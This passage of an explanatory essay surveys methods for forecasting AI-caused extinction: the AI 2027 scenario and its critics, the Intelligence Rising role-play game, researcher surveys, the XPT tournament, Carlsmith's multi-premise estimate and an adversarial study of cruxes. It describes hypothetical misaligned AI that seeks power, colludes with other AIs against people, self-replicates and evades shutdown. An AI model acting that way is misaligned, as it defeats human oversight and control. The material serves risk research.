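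The summer update also stated explicitly that the forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, some of the team had allowed for political delays and others had not. The assumption matters because the team had just published a scenario in which governments do cause a delay. Unlike the earlier story, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after years of work on alignment. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen's hope that development would take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. If governments followed the plan and superintelligence arrived in 2040, that would not refute the team's forecasts, because they assume no such delay.

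### Objections and replies

Much of the technical criticism concerned one assumption about time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In early 2025 the best public model had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.5 months, and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years. That is about 80,000 times as long, or a little over 16 doublings. At 4.5 months each, these doublings would take about 73 months and end in 2031.

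Lifland gave this steady pace a 45% chance. He gave another 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The same 16 doublings then take 37 months and end in 2028, about three years earlier than at the steady pace. On this curve, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so AI systems reach an unlimited time horizon around the end of 2028. The measured horizon has little influence on that date, which would be the same if the systems had started at 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes. These calculations leave out AI's effect on its own development and the time needed to make it cheap and fast.

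Lifland revised the model in May 2025 after outside criticism, moving the median of each of his two methods back by two years. A blogger called titotal then published a long critique. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the team defended this kind of forecasting but conceded several points. It dropped one of its arguments for the accelerating curve and admitted that a graph it had posted on social media did not show a typical run of the model. The team also found an error in its code that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way, which shifted one model's median by about nine months.

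The current model relies less on time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would need. It gives more weight to how much AI speeds up software engineers, and some to AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs to each method, and the team acknowledged that it might have leaned unconsciously toward its existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasters would be.

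FutureSearch had expected later dates from the beginning. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* explains that even a well-defined project requires decisions about where to start and how to divide the work among many AI agents, and warns that forecasting within a model makes it hard to consider every factor. According to Antena 3, Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk management, objected more broadly that AI would need many more practical skills and that the inertia of the real world will delay any complete change in society. Lifland partly accepts this. His median for the step from automated coding to superintelligence is two years, but he gives about a 20% chance that it takes ten years or more. He pays more attention to fast versions because people would have time to respond to slow ones.

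Filan also objected that if aligning a superintelligence is too hard for people, it might be too hard for Agent-4, which succeeds at the first attempt in the scenario. Lifland replied that Agent-4 puts in perhaps a thousand times as much effective effort as human researchers could, and may only have to pass on goals it already has. Filan also pointed out that with three equally advanced companies, no single AI would influence the whole government. Lifland expected a small lead to grow as systems improve, since a company with better AI gets more from each chip and can outbid its rivals. He was not sure of this, and said that three misaligned AIs could probably cooperate against people anyway.

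Other critics dislike the form itself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction. According to jasmi.news, some argue that it hides how much influence people have over events and uses the authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027* recommends reading it both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to convert the reader. The authors deny hoping to bring about what they describe, and they offered $2,500 for any high-quality alternative scenario. The offer was meant to keep one story from having to represent a very wide range of possible futures, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternatives followed.

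### Intelligence Rising

In a role-play, different players decide what each actor does, so one team doesn't have to imagine everyone's choices. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) compares the available methods and concludes that none reliably predicts the future of AI. Novels and films have to be entertaining, and they tend to show AI as robots because an algorithm is hard to show. Surveys record what people think but not why, and all the answers could be wrong in the same way. Trends can stop holding. Role-play brings experts and others together to explore how decisions interact, and Shahar Avin considers it underused, though he warns that the results depend heavily on the players' knowledge and the facilitator's skill. He has a stake in this conclusion because he helped create Intelligence Rising, the best-documented game of this kind.

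The game in its basic form has four teams. Two play countries, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything its members think of, and divides its research effort among lines of AI development. Teams commit to these choices without knowing the others' choices, and they can keep some secret afterward. A facilitator then decides what happens, using scores for each team's budget and military, diplomatic and cyber power, but much of the decision is judgment made on the spot. For example, if China's team secretly tries to steal a company's model in the same turn that the company tightens its security, the facilitator rules on whether the theft succeeds and who finds out.

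Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, analyze 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Three facilitators separately listed what they had learned, and then sorted their notes into 12 recurring patterns. Among them:

- Teams usually spied on one another, and stealing AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events of all.
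- Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally.
- American companies sided with the United States and Chinese ones with China, and the bloc that was losing the race often used force to stop the other from deploying the most advanced AI.
- Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time.
- Cooperation usually came only when governments imposed it, and even then deception was common.
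- Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI but did not stop it.

Good outcomes almost always required coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete. The facilitators became more worried about war and more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries.

Some of these patterns also appear in AI Futures Project's story, including the theft of a model and companies that race despite warnings. This overlap does not strongly confirm the patterns, because both the story and the games draw on people who were already interested in AI risk. The five games played at conferences all took place within the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common. Unlike the games, the story gives one company a clear lead.

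### What a played outcome is evidence of

If war had broken out in 11 of the 43 games, the rate would be 26%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Both figures would apply only to games that these three facilitators run for similar players. More games would shrink the margin without bringing the rate any closer to the chance of a real war. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not present rates from the games as real-world probabilities. They summarize the patterns with words like "often" and "usually," and point out that the facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They also had written records for only 17 of the games.

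The problem is worse for extinction because the facilitator decides whether an advanced AI turns out to be safe. Players can show how a race leads a company to skip safety tests, but they cannot discover whether the untested system would have killed anyone, because the exercise doesn't include a real one.

Starting conditions also decide part of the result. The AI Futures Project's exercise takes four hours and begins in April 2027 of its story, when a company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it, so the theft can't count as a finding. The project starts there because it considers this the last point in the story that is "anywhere close to a robust prediction," so the exercise covers the part it knows least about. What happens next varies a great deal. The project reports that the AI sometimes follows human intentions and is sometimes misaligned, that cyberattacks always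 occur, and that a few games end in a world war.

These exercises provide good evidence of how informed people reason under pressure and how decisions can combine. If an agreement collapses in even one game because one side cannot verify the other's compliance, negotiators can check a real draft for the same weakness. A game reveals more when its players think like the people they represent. The facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other. Playing a Chinese leader is presumably harder for them, and 21 of the 43 games took place in Britain.

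Researchers can learn more from an exercise by changing one assumption and keeping the rest the same. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, for example, the policy advice varied with the definition of AGI and the lead time that participants assumed. Participants who picture an AI that does most paid work might propose policies on jobs and taxes, while those who picture one that can improve itself might propose limits on who may run it. A long lead time leaves room for testing and treaties, but a short one favors measures that a government can take alone within weeks. Comparing the results can't show which definition or lead time will match reality, but it does give officials reason to settle those two questions before they adopt any recommendations.

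## How probabilities of extinction are obtained

Role-plays and stories show how decisions could lead to extinction, but a probability has to come from somebody's judgment. Some researchers have sent a short questionnaire to thousands of AI specialists, and others have paid a much smaller group to forecast and debate for months. A single analyst can also split the outcome into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply them. Most of the best-known figures date from 2021 to 2023, before today's AI systems existed.

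### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025) reports a survey emailed in October 2023 to people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). About 18,500 of the emails reached a working address, and 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%.

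A low response rate matters most if people who worry about AI are more likely to reply. To limit this bias, the researchers described the subject only as the future of AI progress. They also offered $50 for a questionnaire that took a median of 16 minutes, after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate substantially. They then compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents. People in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common, but most such characteristics were not significantly related to people's views on advanced AI. Only about 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of machines smarter than humans, so people with a strong prior interest did not dominate the sample. Some bias is still possible, because respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities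 to extremely bad outcomes.

The survey asked all respondents about high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed that such machines would exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)." The median for the extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. The mean is higher because some respondents gave much larger answers, and 38% gave at least 10%.

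The 5% is often quoted as the chance that AI will cause extinction, but the question differs from that in several ways. It takes for granted that someone builds the machines, it has no deadline, and its "e.g." admits disasters that people survive. Each respondent therefore also answered one of three more direct questions:

| What the respondent estimated | Respondents | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
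|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median probability of extinction was 5% for AI advances in general and 10% for losing control of AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than the probability for all of them. But different people answered each question. In the first group, 47% gave a probability of 10% or more, compared with 51% in the second, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The medians exaggerate this gap because people tend to give round numbers. When the share answering 10% or more rises from just under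 half to just over half, the median, which is the figure newspapers report, jumps from 5% to 10%.

The same habit can also hide a real change. The median for the extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but between 2022 and 2023 the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. A separate survey of AI researchers in 2019 had a median of 2%.

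Wording had a larger effect on dates. Some respondents named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues count such effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They also cite an extreme case from the XPT, whose organizers asked college graduates about AI. The median answer was 5% in one format and about 1 in 15 million in another, which included examples of the odds of rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less influenced by the format, but nobody gave them the same test.

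None of the survey's questions was about extinction alone. A respondent who expected humanity to survive under permanent AI rule could give the same answer as one who expected everyone to die, so the results cannot be used to separate the two views.

### Asking people who work on the risk

The highest recent estimates come from people who work on reducing the risk. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34.1%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

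The question covered every cause, not only AI, and respondents understood disempowerment in different ways. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not use the term for a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. The 25% is therefore not an estimate of the probability of extinction, and some of the disagreement behind it is about what disempowerment means.

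Selection is a more serious problem here than in the survey of AI authors. People who think such a disaster is very unlikely have little reason to make a career of preventing it, and the organizers invited leaders from among the people who had made that career choice. The organizers acknowledged this bias and noted that counting only people who agreed to share their answers added to it. The lowest of the 59 answers, 5%, equals the median among AI authors in 2023, although the questions were different and AI had advanced considerably in between. The bias doesn't show that the leaders are wrong, since people who have studied a danger for years may have good reasons to fear it. However, a poll of people who gathered because they share a concern adds very little to those reasons.

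### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The AI authors spent about a quarter of an hour on dozens of questions, while the 169 participants in the XPT had months, from June to October 2022. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, explained the design in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). His team spent about six months writing definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction. Every participant forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100 and answered some of 45 shorter-range questions.

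The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters formed teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and they revised their forecasts.
3. The organizers merged these teams so that each contained both groups, and participants revised again.
4. Each team saw the forecasts of other teams and could make final changes.

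Participants explained their forecasts at each stage and wrote more than five million words in total. The first stage also provided an independent answer to compare with the final one, a comparison that the Millennium Project's real-time Delphi did not allow.

The experts worked or published on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. Philip Tetlock's research team asked applicants for their views on existential risk in its open call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were therefore not a random sample of their professions, and the selection probably raised their estimates of AI risk, though nobody knows by how much.

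The final medians for 2100 were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about 0.004% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |

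In the rows for AI and nuclear weapons, the experts are specialists in the row's subject. The rows are easy to confuse. Later in the same interview, Karger recalls the disagreement about AI extinction as 6% versus 1%, but those are the figures for extinction from any cause.

Experts and superforecasters agreed about the risk of extinction from natural causes, which geologists and astronomers can estimate from records. Karger infers from this that the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything, or worse at handling tiny probabilities. The two groups disagreed about risks for which no such record exists. The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction by AI and about seven times for extinction by nuclear weapons, so the disagreement over AI was not unusual in relative terms. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg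 and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI.

The ratio of eight is uncertain. Grace and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the medians of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters. The intervals overlap slightly, and the AI experts' interval is wide partly because the group was small. Other experts also gave higher probabilities of extinction by AI than the superforecasters did. The median was 2% among nuclear and biological specialists and 4.75% among 15 people who study existential risk in general, and neither group's interval overlaps the superforecasters'. The finding that experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters is therefore better supported than the exact figure of 3%.

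Both groups thought AI was much more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than all of it. The experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was less than a fifth, though dividing one median by another gives only a rough idea of what a typical participant thought. The lower estimates for extinction fit RAND's emphasis on how hard it would be to reach the last isolated communities.

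The superforecasters also placed more than nine-tenths of the risk of extinction by AI in the second half of the century. Their median probabilities were 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. The figure for 2100 depends on how soon they thought dangerous systems would exist, so anyone who now expects advanced AI much earlier than the superforecasters did in 2022 can't simply adopt it.

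Some individuals are also much further apart than the group averages. When the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about the risk, the concerned side gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and the skeptics gave 0.12%.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

Tournament organizers can't wait until 2100 to find out whose extinction forecasts to reward. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge that standard forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term substitutes for the long-run outcomes are hard to find.

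According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the XPT therefore paid participants for arguments that persuaded others, for correct forecasts of smaller events on the way to extinction, such as a limited nuclear exchange, and for correctly guessing what other participants would forecast. This last reward, called reciprocal scoring, applied to questions about dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. The organizers could score these predictions as soon as the tournament ended.

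Suppose a forecaster must guess *m*, the median forecast of another group, and loses (*g* − *m*)² points for a guess of *g*. Her best guess is the value she expects *m* to have on average. If she believes the other group has the same evidence and is trying to find the truth, she has no reason to expect its median to be above or below her own best estimate. She therefore does best by estimating the truth as well as she can and reporting that estimate.

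The reasoning fails when a forecaster thinks the other group is biased. If she puts the risk at 1% but expects the others to say 4%, the scoring rewards her for predicting 4%. The XPT allowed for this by keeping the two answers separate, so she could enter 1% as her own forecast and 4% as her prediction of theirs. But her reward then depends on the 4%, so she gains nothing directly from getting the 1% right. The organizers could only hope that people who studied the evidence closely enough to predict others well would also make better forecasts of their own.

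Participants could also score well by all settling on the same wrong number. The background material for the question on AI extinction listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were 5%. If all the participants had expected one another to say 5%, they could all have predicted one another correctly, whatever the true risk. The final medians were 3% and 0.38%, so the participants did not fully converge on 5%, but some experts may have stayed near the figure they had just read.

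Participants with high reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's forecasts, tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the best-scoring fifth had a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts. In experiments on short-range questions, people who predict others well tend to be more accurate, but nobody has shown this for forecasts that reach decades ahead, so these results don't establish that the risk is low.

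There are other possible explanations for the superforecasters' higher scores. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' estimates, and the superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' estimates. This may be because they belong to a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years. People also often assume that others think much as they do. Someone who does this will score well if their own estimate is near the middle of the group and badly if it is very high, even if the very high estimate is correct.

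The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions, whose answers are now known, and their beliefs about long-range risk. Accuracy scores have therefore not settled the matter either.

### Multiplying the steps

A person who answers "5%" in a survey or a tournament may have no clear idea where the number came from. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made the sources of his own estimate visible by splitting the outcome into six premises. He was then working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. The premises concern AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans toward objectives, and understand what they could do by gaining power over people. He estimated each premise on the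 assumption that all the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
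| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. The probabilities can be multiplied even though the premises depend on one another, because the chance that two things both happen equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Kilian and colleagues did not ask for such conditional estimates.

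Carlsmith's 5% leaves out misuse of AI by people and other routes to disaster, so his estimate of existential catastrophe from AI in general would have to be at least as high. But all six premises could be true without anyone dying. A forecaster who wanted the chance of extinction would have to multiply by a seventh factor, the probability that AI systems in control of the world kill everyone. If that were 50%, roughly what many of those who wrote *AI 2027* believed, the result would be about 2.6%.

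Small changes to the factors can have a large combined effect. If each factor rises by a tenth of its value, with the last one capped at 1, the product becomes 0.715 × 0.88 × 0.44 × 0.715 × 0.44 × 1, or about 8.7%. If each falls by a tenth, the product is 2.7%. The higher result is about three times the lower, yet few people could say whether the chance of strong incentives, for example, is 80% or 88%. Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable" and hoped that readers would debate the premises instead of the total.

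The table also shows that such a debate could matter most for the third and fifth premises, on the difficulty of alignment and on whether people could stop the damage from spreading. Each has a probability of 40%, and someone who was certain of both and accepted Carlsmith's other numbers would get an overall probability of 32%. Raising the last premise to 100% would barely change the result, because it is already close to certain.

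In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, but he must have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises, which concern alignment and control. With his other original numbers unchanged, certainty that the systems would be feasible by 2070 would have raised his estimate to 7.9%, and certainty about the incentives as well would have raised it only to 9.9%.

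A common objection to this method is that multiplying many steps together makes the final estimate too low. People are reluctant to call any step nearly certain, and each underestimate lowers the product. If six steps each have a true probability of 95%, the chance of all six is about 74%, but an analyst who puts each at 80% will get 26%. People also find it hard to fully assume that the earlier steps are true when they estimate a later one. In a world where the first three of Carlsmith's premises are true, companies have strong reasons to deploy AI and dangerous AI is much easier to build than safe AI, so serious trouble is more likely than it seems today. An analyst who forgets to imagine that world will give the fourth premise too low a probability.

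Carlsmith knew of the problem and added an appendix on the pitfalls of multi-step arguments. The objection is a sound warning, but it does not show that his figure was too low, because the steps may really have been uncertain. The same caution can also make an estimate too high. If an analyst lists five things that must all go right for humanity to keep control of AI and gives each an 80% chance, the chance of success is only 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of failure. An analyst can check for this bias by calculating the probabilities of disaster and of safety separately. If they add up to much less than 100%, caution about the individual steps is probably the reason.

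### The estimates side by side

In the table below, only the tournament's figures compare different groups on the same outcome and date. The other rows don't show how much of the difference between two groups comes from their beliefs about AI and how much comes from the question they were asked. Every estimate except the safety leaders' is from 2023 or earlier, and the people who gave it may think differently now.

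| Outcome | Date | Group | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | None | AI authors, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI | None | AI authors, 2023 | Median 5% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | None | AI authors, 2023 | Median 10% |
| Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI | Within 100 years | AI authors, 2023 | Median 5% |
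| Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | AI safety leaders, 2026 | Median 25%, mean 34.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | XPT AI experts, 2022 | Median 3% |
| Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Median 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | XPT AI experts, 2022 | Median 12% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Median 2% |
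| Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | About 5% |
| Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | Carlsmith, 2022 | More than 10% |

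## Why forecasters still disagree after exchanging arguments

At the end of the XPT, the AI experts were still far more worried about extinction by AI than the superforecasters were, and neither group had persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly encountered the case for AI risk, while others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller, more intensive study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 to test these explanations. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must state each other's views fairly and work out together what evidence would change their minds.

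### Eight weeks of argument

The researchers recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction by AI below 1% in the XPT. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the researchers expected each of them to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

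The skeptics prepared by reading *Most Important Century*, a series by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Both groups argued on a private forum. Each participant also had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group. On these calls, they summarized each other's views and then looked for questions that might change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

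All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this more narrowly than most writers do. It counted only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive and well fed would not count.

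| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians narrowed by about five points, almost entirely because six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of the six cited regulation or the public reaction to AI, which had grown quickly after the release of GPT-4. Another now gave more weight to an AI takeover that people survive, which is still a danger but falls outside the definition. The debate itself may therefore have done little to bring the groups' views closer.

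The groups also disagreed about disasters well short of extinction. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median skeptic gave 1%. The difficulty of reaching the last isolated survivors, a major factor in RAND's analysis, therefore explains only part of the disagreement about extinction.

### Did they understand each other?

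The researchers examined four possible explanations: the two sides had not engaged with or understood each other, they expected different developments by 2030, they expected different developments in the longer run, or they had different worldviews.

To test the first, they asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants' account of the skeptical case closely matched the skeptics' own, which was that extinction requires many steps, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for the risk are mostly theoretical. The skeptics described the case for concern about as well, citing the difficulty of alignment, the speed of progress and the incentives to be careless.

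In their summary, Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the first explanation, but in their conclusion they call it strong. Moderate seems right, because a person can recite an argument without seeing why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Recruitment also favored stubborn skeptics, since anyone the XPT had persuaded to go above 1% would not have qualified as a skeptic.

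### What a crux is worth

If the groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, events by 2030 should bring their forecasts closer together. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. They estimated how likely each event was and how high the risk would be if it happened. The researchers then used these answers to calculate each person's implied estimate of the risk if the event did not happen.

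They used two measures. The *value of information* is how much one person expects to learn from the answer. Suppose someone's estimate of the risk is *p*, and they give a chance *c* that the answer will be yes. Their estimate would become *p*₁ after a yes and *p*₀ after a no. Then:

value of information = *c* × D(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × D(*p*₀, *p*)

where D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). D measures how far the answer moves the person, as the improvement they would expect in their score under a logarithmic scoring rule. For example, a forecaster at 20% sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would move to 28% if it did and 15.7% if it didn't. The question is then worth about 2% of the maximum, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

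The *value of discrimination* measures how much closer two people expect their views to be once they know the answer to a question. The researchers illustrate it with a skeptic and a concerned participant, given the aliases Blake and Yael. The question was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

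| | Chance of the finding | Estimate if it is made | Estimate if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, now at 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, now at 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap, now 22.7 points | | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

The researchers combined the two probabilities of the finding using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. The study reports 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. The researchers seem to have calculated the percentage on their logarithmic scale and then applied it to the gap in points.

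That one point comes entirely from the disagreement about how likely the finding is. Yael gives the finding a 31.5% chance, and with that weighting Yael's two possible estimates average 22.9%, the figure Yael started with. The same holds for any consistent forecaster, because someone who expects to become more worried should already be more worried. Blake thinks the finding is less likely, so by Blake's odds Yael will probably end up lower. One skeptic worked out this rule during the study after seeing a 50% chance of revising their own forecast within seven years, almost certainly upward, and concluded that the forecast must already be too low.

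### The leading cruxes

The table shows the median answers to six of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so a row may not match any one person's answers. The last column shows the figures for the median pair of opponents.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned, skeptics | Concerned estimate if yes, if no | Skeptics' estimate if yes, if no | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1%, 0.1% | 5% smaller |
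| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 19% | 0.2%, 0.12% | 2% smaller |
| The computing needed for the best performance in a major field of AI falls 100-fold in a month | 15%, 2% | 32%, 23% | 0.3%, 0.1% | 1% smaller |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction by AI reaches 5% | 30%, 5% | 28%, 17% | 1%, 0.02% | 0.6% smaller |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5%, 5% | 2%, 24% | 0.1%, 0.1% | 2% larger |
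| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32% | 0.1%, 0.1% | 10% larger |

The last question would probably widen the disagreement between the groups. Both expected the answer to be no, which would make the concerned participants more worried but leave the median skeptic's forecast unchanged.

Several popular topics were poor cruxes. Questions about faster American economic growth and mandatory testing of AI systems had no value of information for the median person in either group. Another question was whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture or one of the problems on the Hilbert and Millennium Prize lists that were still open in 2023, such as the Riemann hypothesis. If it did, the median skeptic's estimate would rise only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant would be slightly less worried than if it did not.

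The evaluator's finding was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents, counting both the ten-minute and hour-long versions of the question. Most of the expected convergence would come from the case where the evaluator doesn't make the finding, which would reassure the concerned group a little.

It is unclear whether any evaluation has since met the question's standard, which requires an evaluator to conclude that leading models have all three abilities, in real conditions or a close simulation. The escapes from test environments that Samuel Marks described are related evidence, but they do not show that a model can keep running once people try to shut it down. "Evading deactivation" is also vague. It could mean renting space from several cloud companies for spare copies, or the much harder task of hiding inside guarded data centers.

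If an evaluator reached that conclusion, the skeptics' answers imply that their median forecast would rise tenfold to 1%, although an appendix to the study gives the new median as 0.25%. Two skeptics said they would go to 5%. One of them, Kim, started at 0.02% and feared an AI virus that nobody could detect or hunt down. Another skeptic, James, doubted that the finding would mean much, because the abilities might be weak and people would respond by strengthening their safeguards. Even at 1%, the median skeptic would still be far below the concerned group.

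Different expectations for 2030 therefore explain little of the disagreement, at least when each question is considered separately. The study did not ask how people would react if several surprising things happened together. Probability theory also limits how far a skeptic can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%.

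The conditional answers are also unreliable. One question asked participants what their estimates would be if AI caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant would have raised their estimate to 37%. After an hour, the median answer was 17%, which was below the starting estimate, so the same disasters would now have made them less concerned. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet some of them lowered their estimates during the study because of policy developments.

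### Closer over a thousand years

The groups sounded much more alike when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harm. A survey near the end of the project covered six outcomes:

- extinction through deliberate human misuse of AI
- extinction that AI causes intentionally
- extinction that AI causes by accident
- a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level
- very low well-being because people misuse AI
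- very low well-being because of AI itself

Very low well-being meant a score below 4 out of 10 for life satisfaction in the median country, which was Bolivia in 2020–2022, at about 5.7. The median chances that at least one of the six would occur were:

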